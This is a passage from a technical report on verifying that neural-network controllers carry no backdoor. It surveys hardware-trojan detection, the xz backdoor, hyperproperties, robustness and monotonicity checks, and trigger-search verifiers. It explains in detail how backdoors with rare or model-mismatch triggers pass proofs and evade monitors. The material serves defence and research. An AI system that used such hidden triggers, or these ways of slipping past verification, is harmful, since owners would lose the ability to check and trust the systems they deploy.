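The condition has to cover actions that the honest controller rarely takes. Once the level has settled within 0.2 metres of the mark, the honest controller uses pump actions of at most 0.1, where the error is 0.01. An engineer who measures the error in normal operation, with demand varying by up to 0.1 metres, might therefore set the bound at 0.11. The safe action set would then allow an action of 0.5 at a level of 1.39 metres. With the stronger pump and the highest demand, the level would reach 1.39 + 0.55 + 0.1 = 2.04 metres, and the tank would overflow. A backdoor can take this action, although the honest controller never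 would.

The honest controller's proven long-run accuracy is twice the bound, so raising the bound from 0.1 to 0.15 metres worsens that accuracy from 0.2 to 0.3 metres. The unicycle benchmark has the opposite problem, because its disturbance limit is so small that it allows for almost no error in the model of the car's acceleration.

Some model errors are too large for any workable bound. Suppose demand is steady and the pump acts one step late, a delay the model omits. In the model, u = −0.5x and the overshooting controller u = −1.5x both meet the tank's convergence condition throughout the envelope, even with the pump's limits included. A backdoor that switches from the first controller to the second therefore passes the proof for every value of its trigger.

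In the real tank, the first controller gives x(t+1) = x(t) − 0.5x(t−1), and the level still settles, with the amplitude of its oscillations multiplied by about 0.71 at each step. The second gives x(t+1) = x(t) − 1.5x(t−1), which multiplies the amplitude by about 1.22 at each step until the pump reaches its limits. The level then keeps oscillating about half a metre either side of the mark. The convergence proof does not hold for this tank, but the failure appears only when the trigger is present.

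The delay can make the level differ from the model's by up to a metre, because the late action and the current one can each be 0.5 metres in opposite directions. No controller could withstand a disturbance that large at every step, so the engineer has to include the delay in the model by adding the previous action as an extra state. The convergence proof then fails for the backdoored controller. A similar timing detail determines the result in the ARCH pendulum benchmark.

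A backdoor's trigger can also be the mismatch between the model and the real system. A controller with memory can compare each new level with the one the model predicts from the controller's last action. In the model, the two never differ by more than 0.1 metres, so behaviour that requires a larger difference never occurs in the analysis, however many starting states and inputs the proof covers.

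The owner can make the same comparison while the plant runs. If the difference exceeds 0.1 metres, the proof's assumptions have failed, and the owner can switch to a backup controller. With the delayed pump, this check would raise an alarm whenever the controller changed its action by much more than 0.1 metres from one step to the next. But the alarm comes one step after the action, so the backup needs enough room to recover. The backup also has to work on the real plant, not only in the inaccurate model.

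## What have hardware and software security learned about specifying the absence of a backdoor?

Ruling out a backdoor that a specification permits requires a stricter specification. Chip designers have tried to write such specifications for circuits, and software security researchers have tried to write them for server programs, but both have had difficulty.

### A queue with nothing to read

Many chips contain queues that hold data until another component is ready for it. When the read signal is on and the queue is not empty, the output wires carry the oldest item. When the read signal is off, the wires still carry some value, but no legitimate component uses it, so designers rarely specify what it should be. *Verification Techniques for Hardware Security* (Fern, 2016) uses such a queue to explain a kind of hardware trojan, which is malicious circuitry added to a chip. The trojan puts a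 secret, such as an encryption key, on the output wires whenever the read signal is off. Every proper read still returns the right item, so the circuit meets its specification.

Designers also deliberately leave some outputs unspecified by marking them as "don't care". The synthesis software (the program that turns a design into logic gates) can then use whichever values make the circuit smallest. One of Fern's examples is a small circuit that transforms data according to a two-bit control code.

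| Control code | Output in the design | Output with the trojan |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | the data | the data |
| 01 | the data combined with a secret key | the data combined with a secret key |
| 10 | the data inverted | the data inverted |
| 11 | don't care | the secret key |

Fern compared this trojan with the original design using a commercial equivalence checker, a program that looks for any input on which two circuits differ. The checker found nothing wrong, whether the trojan was in the design's source code or in the finished gates. Even a perfect checker would accept the trojan, because a design with don't-cares allows many different circuits and the one with the trojan is among them. In the same way, a network with a backdoor can be among the controllers that a control envelope allows.

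This kind of trojan can work without a rare trigger. The queue can leak its secret in every idle cycle, so detection methods that search for rarely active circuitry are likely to miss the trojan.

### Checking influence instead of prescribing a value

One remedy is to specify a value for every don't-care. This makes the chip larger, because the synthesis software can no longer choose values that simplify the circuit. Fern measured the increase on a processor for elliptic-curve cryptography with 538 don't-care bits. To find the bits that an attacker could use, Fern compared two copies of the circuit for each bit, one with the bit set to 0 and the other with it set to 1. The bit was safe if no output or register could differ between the copies.

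The comparison found 231 of the 538 bits safe, 35 definitely dangerous and 272 possibly dangerous. The last group was uncertain because the comparison also considered states that the circuit may never enter. One module contained 305 of the bits. Setting them all to zero enlarged that module by 8 per cent, while setting only the dangerous and possibly dangerous ones to zero enlarged it by 1.8 per cent.

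Fern, San and Cheng (2017), in *Detecting Hardware Trojans in Unspecified Functionality Through Solving Satisfiability Problems*, extended the comparison to signals that nobody has marked as don't-cares. The engineer lists pairs (x, C), where x is a signal and C is a condition under which its value should not matter. Let f be everything an attacker can observe. A solver then searches for two values x₀ and x₁ and a state of the circuit for which

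C holds, and f with x = x₀ differs from f with x = x₁.

If it finds them, x has influence when it should have none. For the queue, x is the output data and C is "nobody is reading". The engineer never has to decide what the idle wires should carry. The statement is a relational property, meaning it compares two or more runs of a system. Security researchers call the absence of such influence noninterference.

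Fern and colleagues tried the method on a small adder connected to other components by an on-chip bus. It flagged nothing in the clean design. In a version with a trojan that secretly sent data over the idle bus, it flagged only the two bus signals involved. The analysis took less than a second, and a similar test on a serial port controller took about nine seconds. But the method covers only the pairs on the engineer's list, and the researchers describe identifying them as "still far from complete".

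### Finding the conditions that nobody specified

Fern used mutation testing to look for missing entries. The engineer makes a small change to the design, such as replacing an "and" with an "or", and runs the usual tests. If they still pass, the change has affected something the tests do not check. If the change also alters a signal that an attacker could observe, a trojan could use the same gap.

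Fern made 1,183 such changes to the serial-port controller, and 110 of them passed all 80 tests. Only 32 of those needed inspection, because the other 78 altered neither an observable signal nor the record of which functions the tests had exercised. The three changes ranked most dangerous all affected the data wires of the bus while nothing was reading from the controller. Fern then added a check that these wires change only after a reset or in reply to a read request. It caught all three changes, as well as a trojan that placed data on the wires during every write.

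Mutation testing is slow because the tests must be rerun on each altered design. *Evaluating Assertion Set Completeness to Expose Hardware Trojans and Verification Blindspots* (Fern and Cheng, 2019) presents a faster method that starts from the assertions engineers have already written. An assertion has the form "if this condition holds, the signal must have that value". The method searches recorded simulations for conditions under which no assertion about a given signal applies. It then uses the solver to test each condition and separate harmless gaps from those through which information could flow.

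For the output of a simple queue, this produced four unchecked conditions. Three were harmless, and the fourth exposed an ordinary bug. If one component wrote to an empty queue while a second component read from it, the second component received random data. Neither the design nor its assertions covered that case.

Fern and Cheng also analysed the 48 assertions that the chip designer ARM supplies for a widely used bus. They planted a trojan that let two components exchange data through unused register bits, and it violated none of the assertions. Their method found 31 unchecked conditions in the clean system and classed 27 as harmless. Of the other four, two were false alarms and two revealed a possible leak during a reset. In the system with the trojan, the method also flagged the signals that the trojan used. The conditions come from simulations, so the result depends on how thoroughly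 the simulations exercise the design.

### Following a secret through the circuit

Someone who buys a finished circuit block may have neither its assertions nor a trusted version to compare it with. *Hardware Trojan Detection through Information Flow Security Verification* (Nahiyan, Sadi and colleagues, 2017) therefore presents a method that checks where a secret can travel instead of what the circuit computes. The method treats the wire that carries one bit of an encryption key as stuck first at 0 and then at 1. Standard software for generating chip tests then searches for inputs that make the difference visible at a register or output.

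In an encryption circuit, the key has to influence the encrypted output, so influence alone does not prove the presence of a trojan. Nahiyan and colleagues flag registers that receive the key but do not contribute to the encrypted output. To detect a trojan that leaks the key through that output, they count the gates along each path from the key to the output, since a leak usually passes through far fewer gates than encryption does.

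The method found the trojans in all 18 test circuits, taking about six minutes at most. In one circuit, the researchers had added a counter that delayed the leak by about a million clock cycles. A formal verification tool missed that trojan because it could follow the circuit for only a limited number of cycles. The new method could set the counter's registers directly, much as an invariance proof can cover every value of a controller's step count. All 18 circuits contained a trojan, so the experiment does not measure how often the method raises false alarms on clean ones.

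The path-length test also assumes that synthesis software would remove any useless gates an attacker added to lengthen the leak. But synthesis tools often leave redundant gates in place because finding the smallest circuit for a given function is computationally hard, as *Why You Should Care About Don't Cares* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) points out.

Hu and colleagues used that redundancy to build a trojan that satisfies even a complete specification of the circuit's function. Some combinations of signals inside a circuit can never occur. For example, one wire may always be 0 when another is 1. The trojan outputs a secret if both wires are 1 and the normal value otherwise. In the logical model, it computes the same function as the clean circuit for every input, so an equivalence checker correctly accepts it. An attacker activates the trojan by running the clock too fast, so that one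 signal arrives late and both wires are 1. The trojan resembles the tank controller whose trigger was a mismatch between the plant and its model, because in both cases the trigger cannot occur in the model being analyzed.

### Three specifications for the xz backdoor

Software security has a simpler starting point, since many backdoors give someone access without permission. In *Differential Property Monitoring for Backdoor Detection*, Brechelmacher, Ničković and colleagues (2024) start with the general rule that every access to a resource requires permission. They try to make this rule precise enough to catch the backdoor discovered in 2024 in xz, a set of data-compression tools for Linux.

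The target was OpenSSH, a program administrators use to log in to servers remotely. On some systems, OpenSSH loads the xz library through another library, which allowed the malicious code to replace the function that checks RSA signatures, one of several kinds of digital signature OpenSSH accepts. If the replacement found a command signed with the attacker's private key, it ran the command with full administrator rights. Otherwise, it checked the signature as usual. Testers without the private key could hardly have triggered the backdoor. A developer, Andres Freund, discovered it after noticing a change in the server's performance.

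Brechelmacher and colleagues wrote their properties in temporal logic, which describes the order of events. The first is

G(session(p) ⇒ O login(p)).

G means "at every moment" and O means "at some earlier moment". The property requires that whenever the server process p opens a user session, its login routine has already finished successfully. A server with the xz backdoor satisfies this property, even though the property seems like a fair definition of a server without a backdoor. The attacker's command runs while the server is still checking the signature, so no session ever opens that could violate the property.

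Adding the function that runs shell commands to the events that require a login fixes this. The property then catches xz, but it still relies on the login routine, which someone could also have tampered with. A stricter version therefore relies on functions in separate libraries. It requires a successful password check or RSA signature check before the server starts any new process. This version also catches xz, but it raises a false alarm when an honest user logs in with an Ed25519 key, which needs neither check.

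| Event that requires permission | What counts as permission | xz attack | Honest Ed25519 login |
|---|---|---|---|
| opening a session | the login routine has succeeded | missed | accepted |
| opening a session or running a shell command | the login routine has succeeded | caught | accepted |
| starting any new process | a password check or an RSA signature check has succeeded | caught | false alarm |

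The researchers knew how the xz backdoor worked when they revised the property. They show that a short formula can exclude the backdoor, but not that anyone would have written the formula beforehand.

### Monitoring two versions against each other

Each revision can fix one fault and introduce another. Brechelmacher and colleagues therefore check a running system against both the old and new versions of a property, a method they call differential property monitoring. When the versions disagree about a run, an engineer determines whether one version missed a backdoor or the other raised a false alarm, and revises the property accordingly. The honest Ed25519 login satisfies the original xz property but violates the strict one, so the monitor flags it without anyone first labeling it as honest.

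In another example, the researchers planted a backdoor in sudo, the Linux command that gives approved users administrator rights. The first property required a valid password but did not exclude unapproved users who had one. The revised property required the user to be on the approved list but no longer required a password. Each would catch a backdoor that the other misses, and comparing them led to a third version that requires both.

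The same method can expose a component that gives false reports. For a password checker with a hidden master password, one property relied on the checker's own verdict, while the other compared the entered password with the stored record. The two properties give different results whenever someone uses the master password, which points to the checker as the source of the problem.

The monitor raises no alarm when both versions make the same mistake. One planted backdoor made OpenSSH accept certain Ed25519 keys that the owner had never registered. Such a login would satisfy the first two properties in the table, because the compromised login routine reports success. Monitoring also works only if the trigger appears during a monitored run, and by then the attacker's command may already have started.

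### What carries over to a controller

An engineer can measure how much freedom a control specification leaves, as Fern and Cheng did for assertions. Averaged over all levels in the envelope, the tank's safe action set contains 91 per cent of the pump's range. Adding the convergence condition, which requires each pump action to reduce the deviation by at least a quarter, lowers this to 21 per cent. An engineer can use this figure to find where a specification is loose, but not to measure harm.

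The remaining freedom is harder to remove from a pump controller than from a circuit. When nobody is reading from a queue, its output wires can carry any constant, so the designer can choose zero, and the only drawback is some extra chip area. But every pump action affects the water level, so an arbitrary constant could make the tank overflow.

Checking influence carries over well to a learned controller if the engineer can name an input that should not matter. In the tank, the water temperature should never affect the pump. A search for two temperatures that produce different actions at the same level would expose the offset backdoor without anyone having to decide which action is right. The search would not expose the backdoor that acts when the level is between 0.50 and 0.51 metres. The level is supposed to affect the pump, just as an encryption key is supposed to affect the encrypted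 output.

A permission rule suits actions that should be exceptional. For the cruise controller, the rule could allow full braking only when the gap is below a certain distance. This would exclude a backdoor that brakes fully when the next car is a kilometre ahead, but not one triggered at a gap just below that distance. For ordinary actions, there is often no natural condition for the rule to require. The tank's pump may run at any moment, and a single action of 0.35 metres can't be recognised as unauthorised on its own.

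Monitoring two versions of the specification would work for the tank. Suppose the loose version requires |x| ≤ 2, and the strict one requires the next deviation to be at most 0.75|x| + 0.1. If the offset backdoor activates at the mark, the deviation after one step is between 0.4 and 0.6 metres, which satisfies the loose version but violates the strict one, which allows only 0.1. A controller without a backdoor would also violate only the strict version if it filled the tank before a busy morning. The engineer could add an exception for that time of day, but an attacker could then use the exception too.

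The hardware methods also benefit from a finite state space and exact logic. The cryptographic processor has 11,232 state elements and therefore far too many states to list, but a solver can still exactly compare two copies of its logic over one clock cycle. A learned controller has a continuous range of states, and a verifier's over-approximation may be too loose to show whether a small difference in the action is real.

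Chip designers can also usually specify the right output whenever it matters. A read from the queue must return the oldest item, and designers often have a trusted design to compare with. To compare a learned controller with a trusted one, engineers would need a controller that already does the job well enough. A complete specification for the automated car on the ring road would have to give the right acceleration for every combination of speeds and distance. Engineers usually train a network because nobody can write such a specification.

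## Can a verifier check that a controller has no backdoor?

Engineers usually cannot write down the right action for every state, but they can require that a trigger make little or no difference to the controller's action. A verifier can check several requirements of this kind without anyone knowing the trigger. Each requirement excludes some backdoors, permits others, and rejects some controllers that have no backdoor.

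### Why one run is not enough

The tank controller's backdoor raises the set point from the mark to 1.7 metres above it at one rare water temperature. The table compares two runs that start at the mark with steady demand and differ only in water temperature, which stays constant during each run.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level at an ordinary temperature | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
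| Pump action | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Level at the rare temperature | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.35 | 1.525 |
| Pump action | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.175 | 0.0875 |

Neither run alone shows that the temperature matters, because the honest controller would produce the first, and a controller that ignores the temperature and always aims for 1.7 metres would produce the second. Comparing the runs shows that the temperature changed what the pump did.

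Clarkson and Schneider (2009) made this distinction precise in *Hyperproperties*. A trace is the sequence of states in one run, and a system is the set T of all its traces. A trace property P is a set of acceptable traces, and the system satisfies it if T ⊆ P. A verifier can therefore judge each trace separately. The tank's safety and convergence specifications are trace properties, and so is access control, the kind of rule researchers used to describe the xz backdoor.

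A hyperproperty H is a set of acceptable systems, each represented by its set of traces. A system with trace set T satisfies H if T ∈ H. Whether a trace is acceptable can therefore depend on which other traces the system has. One of Clarkson and Schneider's examples is response time. A requirement that the average response time over all runs be less than a second is a hyperproperty, because a slow run is acceptable if the other runs are fast enough. The same limit applied to each run separately is a trace property.

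Noninterference is the hyperproperty closest to "the trigger makes no difference". It comes from computer security, where commands from users with access to secrets should have no effect on what other users see. For a deterministic system, Clarkson and Schneider write it as follows:

for every trace t in T, there is a trace t′ in T with no secret inputs and the same public events as t.

In the tank, the temperature is the secret input, and the levels and pump actions are the public events. Since a thermometer always gives some reading, a related hyperproperty called observational determinism fits the tank better. It requires that if two traces look the same to the public user at the start, they look the same throughout. So any two runs with the same starting level and the same demand must have the same pump actions, whatever the temperatures.

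No trace property can replace this requirement. Suppose a trace property accepted every controller that ignores the temperature. It would have to accept every run those controllers can produce, including both runs in the table and every other run of the backdoored controller in which the temperature stays constant. So if the temperature never changes during a run, the trace property would also accept the backdoored controller.

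Refining a control envelope does not guarantee this property either. Clarkson and Schneider prove that refinement preserves a requirement that two runs never differ. But an envelope that permits two actions in the same state already violates that requirement, so someone has to check the network itself.

### Comparing two copies of the controller

The usual method is self-composition, which Lamport and Schneider (2021) explain in *Verifying Hyperproperties with TLA*. It treats k copies of the system, running in parallel, as a single system whose state consists of all their states. A requirement on every set of k runs of the original system then becomes an ordinary property of the combined system. For the tank, k is 2. The two tanks start at the same level and have the same demand but different temperatures, and the property is that both pumps always do the same thing.

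This doubles the number of state variables, which is a serious drawback when plants with twelve of them already strain the tools. For a controller without memory, it is enough to compare two copies of the network alone:

π(x, z) = π(x, z′) for every level x and all temperatures z and z′.

If this holds, both pumps take the same action at the first step, so both tanks reach the same level, and the same argument applies at every later step. The check needs no model of the plant, so an inaccurate model cannot invalidate the result. It also needs no time horizon, so errors in the bounds cannot build up over time, and the only initial set it needs is the range of levels that x covers. Differences between the verified network and the program on the processor can still invalidate the result. If the controller has memory, the check must also show that z has no effect on what the controller stores.

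Existing verifiers can check requirements on pairs of inputs with little modification. Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, combine several parts into one network. A small hand-built network generates the pairs of inputs to compare and passes them to two copies of the network under test. Another small network combines the results into a single number, which is zero or positive exactly when the pair meets the requirement. The verifier then only has to prove that this number is never negative. Boetius and Leue note that α,β-CROWN already accepts networks built this way, but they had not yet tried the method in practice.

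### Requiring an input to have no effect

The equation π(x, z) = π(x, z′) applies the hardware researchers' test for influence to a controller. It rules out every backdoor that z triggers, including a switch from u = −0.5x to u = −1.5x, which satisfies the convergence condition. It does not rule out any backdoor that the level triggers.

The closest experiments are about fairness. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, checked whether a personal attribute such as gender could change a network's classification when the other inputs stayed almost the same. They trained networks with up to 50 neurons on public data sets and extended the verifier Marabou to compare two copies of the same network. They counted a change of class only if the network's confidence in one of the two answers was above a chosen threshold.

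For a network that rates credit risk, they proved within 12 seconds that neither gender nor age could change a rating at a confidence threshold of 50 per cent. A second network predicted whether defendants would reoffend. Changing a defendant's ethnicity could alter its predictions even at 99 per cent confidence. At 99.9 per cent, they proved that it could not, but the proof took almost three hours. The proof does not cover predictions with lower confidence, so a backdoor could still make those depend on ethnicity.

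A controller's output is a number rather than a class, so an engineer would allow a small tolerance δ in place of a confidence threshold. The requirement becomes |π(x, z) − π(x, z′)| ≤ δ. The tolerance is needed because training rarely makes an input's influence exactly zero, and a verifier's bounds are rarely tight enough to prove that it is zero. Suppose that the tank's controller acts like the honest one at ordinary temperatures. An extra pump action of δ at every step then moves the level by 2δ in the long run. If δ is one centimetre, a trigger in the temperature could hold the water at most two centimetres from where it would otherwise be.

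An easier way to make a network ignore an input is not to connect it. Boetius and Leue make this point about fairness, and consider it a reason to regard the criterion as too simple. If the temperature should never affect the pump, the tank's owner can unplug the thermometer. The check is more useful when the input has a legitimate purpose in some situations. For example, the controller may need the temperature to keep water moving during a frost. The engineer can then require that the temperature make no difference above 2 degrees, but a trigger at 1 degree would remain possible.

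The requirement rules out good controllers when an input is always useful. In the heated room, a controller that reads only the indoor temperature lets it drift by up to 0.17 degrees. A controller that also measures the weather's effect w could add u = 20 − 0.9x − w and hold the room at exactly 20 degrees, but it would fail the check because its action depends on the weather reading.

### Limiting how fast the action can change

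Instead of banning an input, one can require that small changes in the inputs cause only small changes in the action. Let Ω be the box of inputs under consideration. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, use this definition of global robustness:

for all y and y′ in Ω, if no input differs by more than ε, then |π(y) − π(y′)| ≤ δ.

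They give adaptive cruise control as an example, since a car should not react very differently to two nearly identical traffic situations. A Lipschitz bound states the same idea for all distances at once:

|π(y) − π(y′)| ≤ L·‖y − y′‖,

where ‖y − y′‖ is the largest difference in any one input. A trigger that shifts a measurement by r can then change the action by at most L·r. With L = 1, shifting the tank's level reading by 0.05 metres changes the pump action by at most 0.05 metres. To change it by 0.5 metres with the same shift, the controller would need L = 10.

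This bound excludes sharp triggers, including ones made of ordinary states. One of the tank's backdoors applies u = +0.5 whenever the level is between 0.50 and 0.51 metres. If L is 1 and the controller's action must match the honest one at both ends of that band, the two actions differ by less than four millimetres inside it. The bound also makes testing more informative. Suppose an engineer who knows the right actions tests the controller at every centimetre of the level. Every level is then within half a centimetre of a tested one, so a controller with L = 1 that passes every test differs from the honest one by less than a centimetre between tests. With six inputs and the same number of test values for each, this would take about four million billion tests.

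Inputs in different units need separate limits. Suppose the pump action may change by at most 0.01 metres per degree of water temperature. The backdoor with the moved set point changes the action by up to 0.85 metres, which would require the temperature to change by 85 degrees. A controller without a backdoor could still use the temperature to predict demand, adding 0.1 metres when the water is ten degrees warmer than usual. Setting the limit to zero gives the earlier requirement that the temperature have no effect.

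The Lipschitz bound does not rule out a backdoor whose trigger is far from normal operation. Suppose a controller behaves normally up to one metre above the mark and applies u = x − 1.5 from there to the edge of the envelope. Its action never changes faster than L = 1 allows. After a restart at 1.6 metres, the level rises to 1.7, 1.9 and then 2.3 metres even with steady demand, so the tank overflows. The bound does make the dangerous region smaller, since this backdoor needs a level above 1.4 metres, compared with about 1.08 metres for the steeper one described earlier.

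The bound also leaves a gap for slow drift, because it depends on distance and not on time. An attacker who shifts the level reading by five centimetres at every step has moved it by half a metre after ten steps, and the action may have changed by half a metre too. Small differences in the controller's memory can also build up. If a difference in the stored values can double at each step, a difference of a thousandth grows to more than one in ten steps, although each step looks harmless. The engineer would have to bound the whole sequence or require the stored difference to shrink.

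### How large a network can be

Verifying global robustness has become feasible only recently. According to Boetius and Leue, the verifiers available in 2017 could not do it. In 2024, Athavale and colleagues proved a version of global robustness for networks with up to 50 neurons. For three of their four data sets, the proofs took 50 seconds or less and covered every answer given with more than 50 per cent confidence. For the credit network, they found counterexamples at confidence thresholds below 70 per cent and proved robustness above 75 per cent.

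Comparing two copies is hard when a verifier bounds each copy separately. Suppose the one-neuron heater is in a room between 19 and 21 degrees, and the two copies' temperature readings differ by at most 0.1 degrees. Their actions then differ by at most 0.05 degrees, but separate bounds allow a difference of 1 degree.

Fukuda and colleagues therefore follow the difference through the network, as the earlier tool RaVeN does. The constant terms in a weighted sum cancel, so the difference between the two results depends only on the differences between the inputs. For a neuron that computes max(0, ·), the difference must be approximated. If the difference d between the neuron's two inputs lies between −D and D, RaVeN bounds the difference between its outputs by the lines (d − D)/2 and (d + D)/2. When d is zero, the outputs must be equal, but these lines still allow them to differ by up to D/2.

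The new tool, SABRE, removes much of this error by treating d ≥ 0 and d ≤ 0 as separate cases. In the first case, the difference between the outputs lies between 0 and d, and in the second, it lies between d and 0. SABRE picks the neuron where it estimates this split would tighten the final bound most, splits there, and repeats until it has proved every case, found a real counterexample or run out of time. Fukuda and colleagues tried SABRE only on problems that RaVeN had failed to resolve.

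| Network | Neurons | Problems | Time limit for each | Resolved by RaVeN | Resolved by SABRE in addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision-avoidance advice for aircraft | 305 | 230 | 7 min | 42 | 67 |
| Handwritten digits, fully connected | 1,034 | 156 | 10 min | 31 | 54 |
| Handwritten digits, convolutional | 9,518 | 156 | 10 min | 23 | 27 |
| Small colour photographs | 4,862 | 158 | 30 min to 2 h | 10 | 23 |
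| Traffic signs | 6,287 | 117 | 30 min to 2 h | 9 | 33 |

Together the two tools resolved 319 of 817 problems, or 39 per cent. The collision-avoidance network is the most relevant because it is the only one from a control task and the only one tested over its full operating range. More than half of its problems remained unresolved. For the image networks, "global" covers only a small range of inputs, because every pixel of both inputs had to be within 12 brightness levels, out of 256, of the same pixel in one chosen image.

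Splitting on differences sometimes works less well than the older method, which splits on the sign of a single copy's neuron. On the photographs, two versions of the older method resolved 28 and 31 problems, while SABRE resolved 23. On the collision-avoidance network, they resolved only 12 and 9, while SABRE resolved 67. SABRE is also incomplete, so it could fail on some problems however long it ran.

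These results are still encouraging for controllers as small as those in the ARCH competition. Problems are also easier when few inputs may vary. When Fukuda and colleagues let an eighth of the inputs vary, SABRE resolved 41 of 45 problems, compared with 24 when all inputs could vary. Requiring one input to have no effect is an extreme case, because only that input varies, but it has to vary over its whole range and not just by a small ε.

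### Fixing the direction of the response

For many measurements, engineers know which way the action should change even if they do not know by how much. The pump should never add more water because the level is higher. A cruise controller should never brake harder because the gap is larger. Boetius and Leue show how to express such a requirement, called monotonicity, with two copies of the network. For the tank it is

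if x′ ≥ x, then π(x′, z) ≤ π(x, z).

The controller that adds water when the level is between 0.50 and 0.51 metres violates this condition, because it removes water when the level is just below that range. A cruise controller that normally follows the traffic but brakes fully at one particular gap violates the corresponding condition on the gap.

Monotonicity can extend a proof beyond its initial set. Suppose an engineer has analysed the tank only for levels within a metre of the mark and knows that the controller applies −0.5, the pump's limit, at one metre. By monotonicity, the controller must also apply −0.5 at every higher level, so it cannot have a backdoor triggered by a restart at 1.3 metres. This also rules out the gentle version of the backdoor that satisfies L = 1.

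A monotone controller can still have a backdoor in another input. The backdoor that moves the set point passes a monotonicity check because the pump action still falls as the level rises at every fixed temperature. A switch to u = −1.5x also passes. For some plants, there is no simple monotonicity property to require. For example, to move a balanced pole to the left, a cart may first have to move right so that the pole tips left.

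### Searching for triggers of a known shape

The most direct check is to define a family of possible triggers and determine whether any of them works. Researchers first did this for image classifiers, where a typical trigger is a small patch that makes the network give every image the same wrong label. Two papers from 2022 formulated the check as a verification problem.

*Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks* (Pham and Sun, 2022) covers triggers that are patches of three by three pixels, with the same patch in the same position on every image. For each possible position, the paper's tool lets the nine pixels take any value and computes a condition that the patch must satisfy to change a given image's label to the target. If no patch in any position satisfies the conditions for all images in the set, no trigger of this kind works on all of them. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has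 676 positions to check.

They tested 51 networks trained on clean data to recognise handwritten digits. With up to 100 images at a time, the tool verified 455 of 510 combinations of network and target label. For the 45 smaller networks, which had 10 to 50 neurons in each of three to five hidden layers, the tool took between 14 seconds and almost six hours.

Real triggers do not work every time, and proving that no patch works on all 100 images does not rule out a patch that works on 99. Pham and Sun therefore add a statistical test. If a patch works on a share θ of all images, it works on all of K randomly chosen images with a probability of about θᴷ, which is 59 per cent for θ = 0.9 and K = 5. If the tool can rule out a trigger that works on every image in the group for clearly more than 41 per cent of random groups of five, a trigger with a success rate of 90 per cent is very unlikely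 to exist. For one small network, this test took between 95 and 188 groups for each label.

With these settings, Pham and Sun verified three of six networks for all ten labels and a fourth for nine labels. The four runs took between half an hour and eight hours. Lowering the success rate to 80 per cent left more cases unresolved. This matters for a controller because an attacker who can choose when to use the trigger may need it to work only once.

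*VPN* (Sun, Usman and colleagues, 2022) also looks for a patch with a fixed size, place and pixel values, and allows it to fail on up to k images in a finite test set. Finding k + 1 images that no patch can change to the target label proves that no such trigger exists. Ordinary verifiers can check this for each image, and the paper uses two of them, Marabou and nnenum.

Their experiments mainly show that the method can find triggers. On two small digit networks with a planted backdoor, it found patches that sent about 95 per cent of images to the target label. These patches differed from the planted trigger, sometimes in position. They also worked on 40 to 81 per cent of images in two larger networks with the same backdoor, which suggests a way to examine networks too big to verify. For a traffic-sign network, the solver took 85 minutes to find a patch that made the network read more than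 30 per cent of signs as "turn right". The same patch worked on 60 per cent of signs in a larger network. But a trigger found in a small network transfers to a larger one much more easily than a proof that no trigger exists.

### Why measurements are harder than images

A patch covers nine of 784 pixels, and the rest of the image still shows which digit it is, so the right answer stays the same whatever the patch contains. Most controllers have far fewer inputs, and nearly all of them affect which action is correct. Replacing the tank's level reading with a fixed number should change the pump action even if the controller has no backdoor. The ring-road trigger was a real combination of speeds and distance, so it had a correct acceleration.

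The exception is a controller that takes camera images as input. The checkerboard that Rathbun and colleagues used in Atari games is the kind of patch these methods search for. The object that triggered the backdoor in their real robots changes size and position in the image as the robot moves, so a fixed patch does not describe it.

For other controllers, the engineer has to invent a family. In the tank, one could require that there be no temperature z for which

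π(x, z) ≥ 0.4 at each of the levels x = 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9.

The honest controller passes because it never adds water at or above the mark. The backdoor that moves the set point to 1.7 metres fails because it applies 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4 at the rare temperature. Unlike a ban on using the temperature, this requirement lets an honest controller adjust the pump slightly in warm weather. But an attacker who moved the set point to 0.9 metres would pass, since the pump would do nothing at that level. The engineer can catch this version by lowering the threshold or dropping the highest level, and the attacker can respond with a smaller shift.

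### Honest controllers that fail the checks

A verifier that rules out more kinds of triggers also rejects more controllers, including honest ones. Each honest controller in the last column of the table behaves as it does for a good reason.

| Requirement | A backdoor it permits | An honest controller it rejects |
|---|---|---|
| The temperature has no effect | fills the tank at levels between 0.50 and 0.51 m | anticipates demand from the temperature |
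| The action changes by at most 1 m per metre of level | adds water, with a gentle slope, above 1.5 m | switches the pump fully on or off |
| The action never rises with the level | moves the set point at a rare temperature | stops the pump when a reading is so high that the gauge must be broken |
| No temperature makes the pump add 0.4 m at all four levels | moves the set point to 0.9 m | fills the tank ahead of demand on hot days |

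The last controller in the table may compute exactly the same function as a backdoored one. Moving the set point at a high temperature is a feature if the owner asked for extra water on hot days, but a backdoor if an attacker added it. The owner therefore has to state in advance what the controller should use the temperature for.

Clean networks also fail without any such reason. Pham and Sun found patches for two target labels that worked on at least 80 per cent of images in a clean network. Sun and colleagues found one that worked on 57 per cent of images in one clean network and 68 per cent in another. An owner might want to reject these networks anyway, since an attacker who discovers the patch can use it just like a planted trigger. But if ordinary training often produces such weaknesses, a strict check will reject many honest suppliers' networks.

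The strictest version of global robustness for classifiers requires that no small change to any input alter the class. Athavale and colleagues point out that only a network that gives every input the same label can meet this requirement. Any other network has a boundary between two classes, and two inputs close to it on either side violate the requirement. Athavale and colleagues therefore ignore answers with low confidence. A controller that switches a heater on or off has the same problem at its switching temperature.

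A controller with a continuous output avoids this problem, but safety still sets a lower limit on L. In the tank, the pump action has to change by at least 0.2 metres between the two edges of an envelope of half-width b. L must therefore be at least 0.1/b, which is also the minimum for k in the controllers u = −kx. The more tightly the owner limits the harm inside the envelope, the more loosely they must limit how fast the action changes.

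At the minimum, with b = 2 and L = 0.05, the only controller that reads the level alone and meets both requirements is u = −0.05x. It cannot contain a backdoor, because the requirements fix every one of its actions. But it corrects deviations so weakly that uneven demand can push the level to the edge of the envelope. The honest controller, whose action changes ten times as fast, fails the check.

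## Would a reference controller, a cost bound or a proof of honest training close the gap?

Limits on how an action may respond to its inputs do not say what the right action is, which is why they let some triggers through and reject some honest controllers. An owner who already has a trusted controller can state the right action directly. Call that controller the reference, π_ref, and require

|π(x) − π_ref(x)| ≤ ε for every x in the domain.

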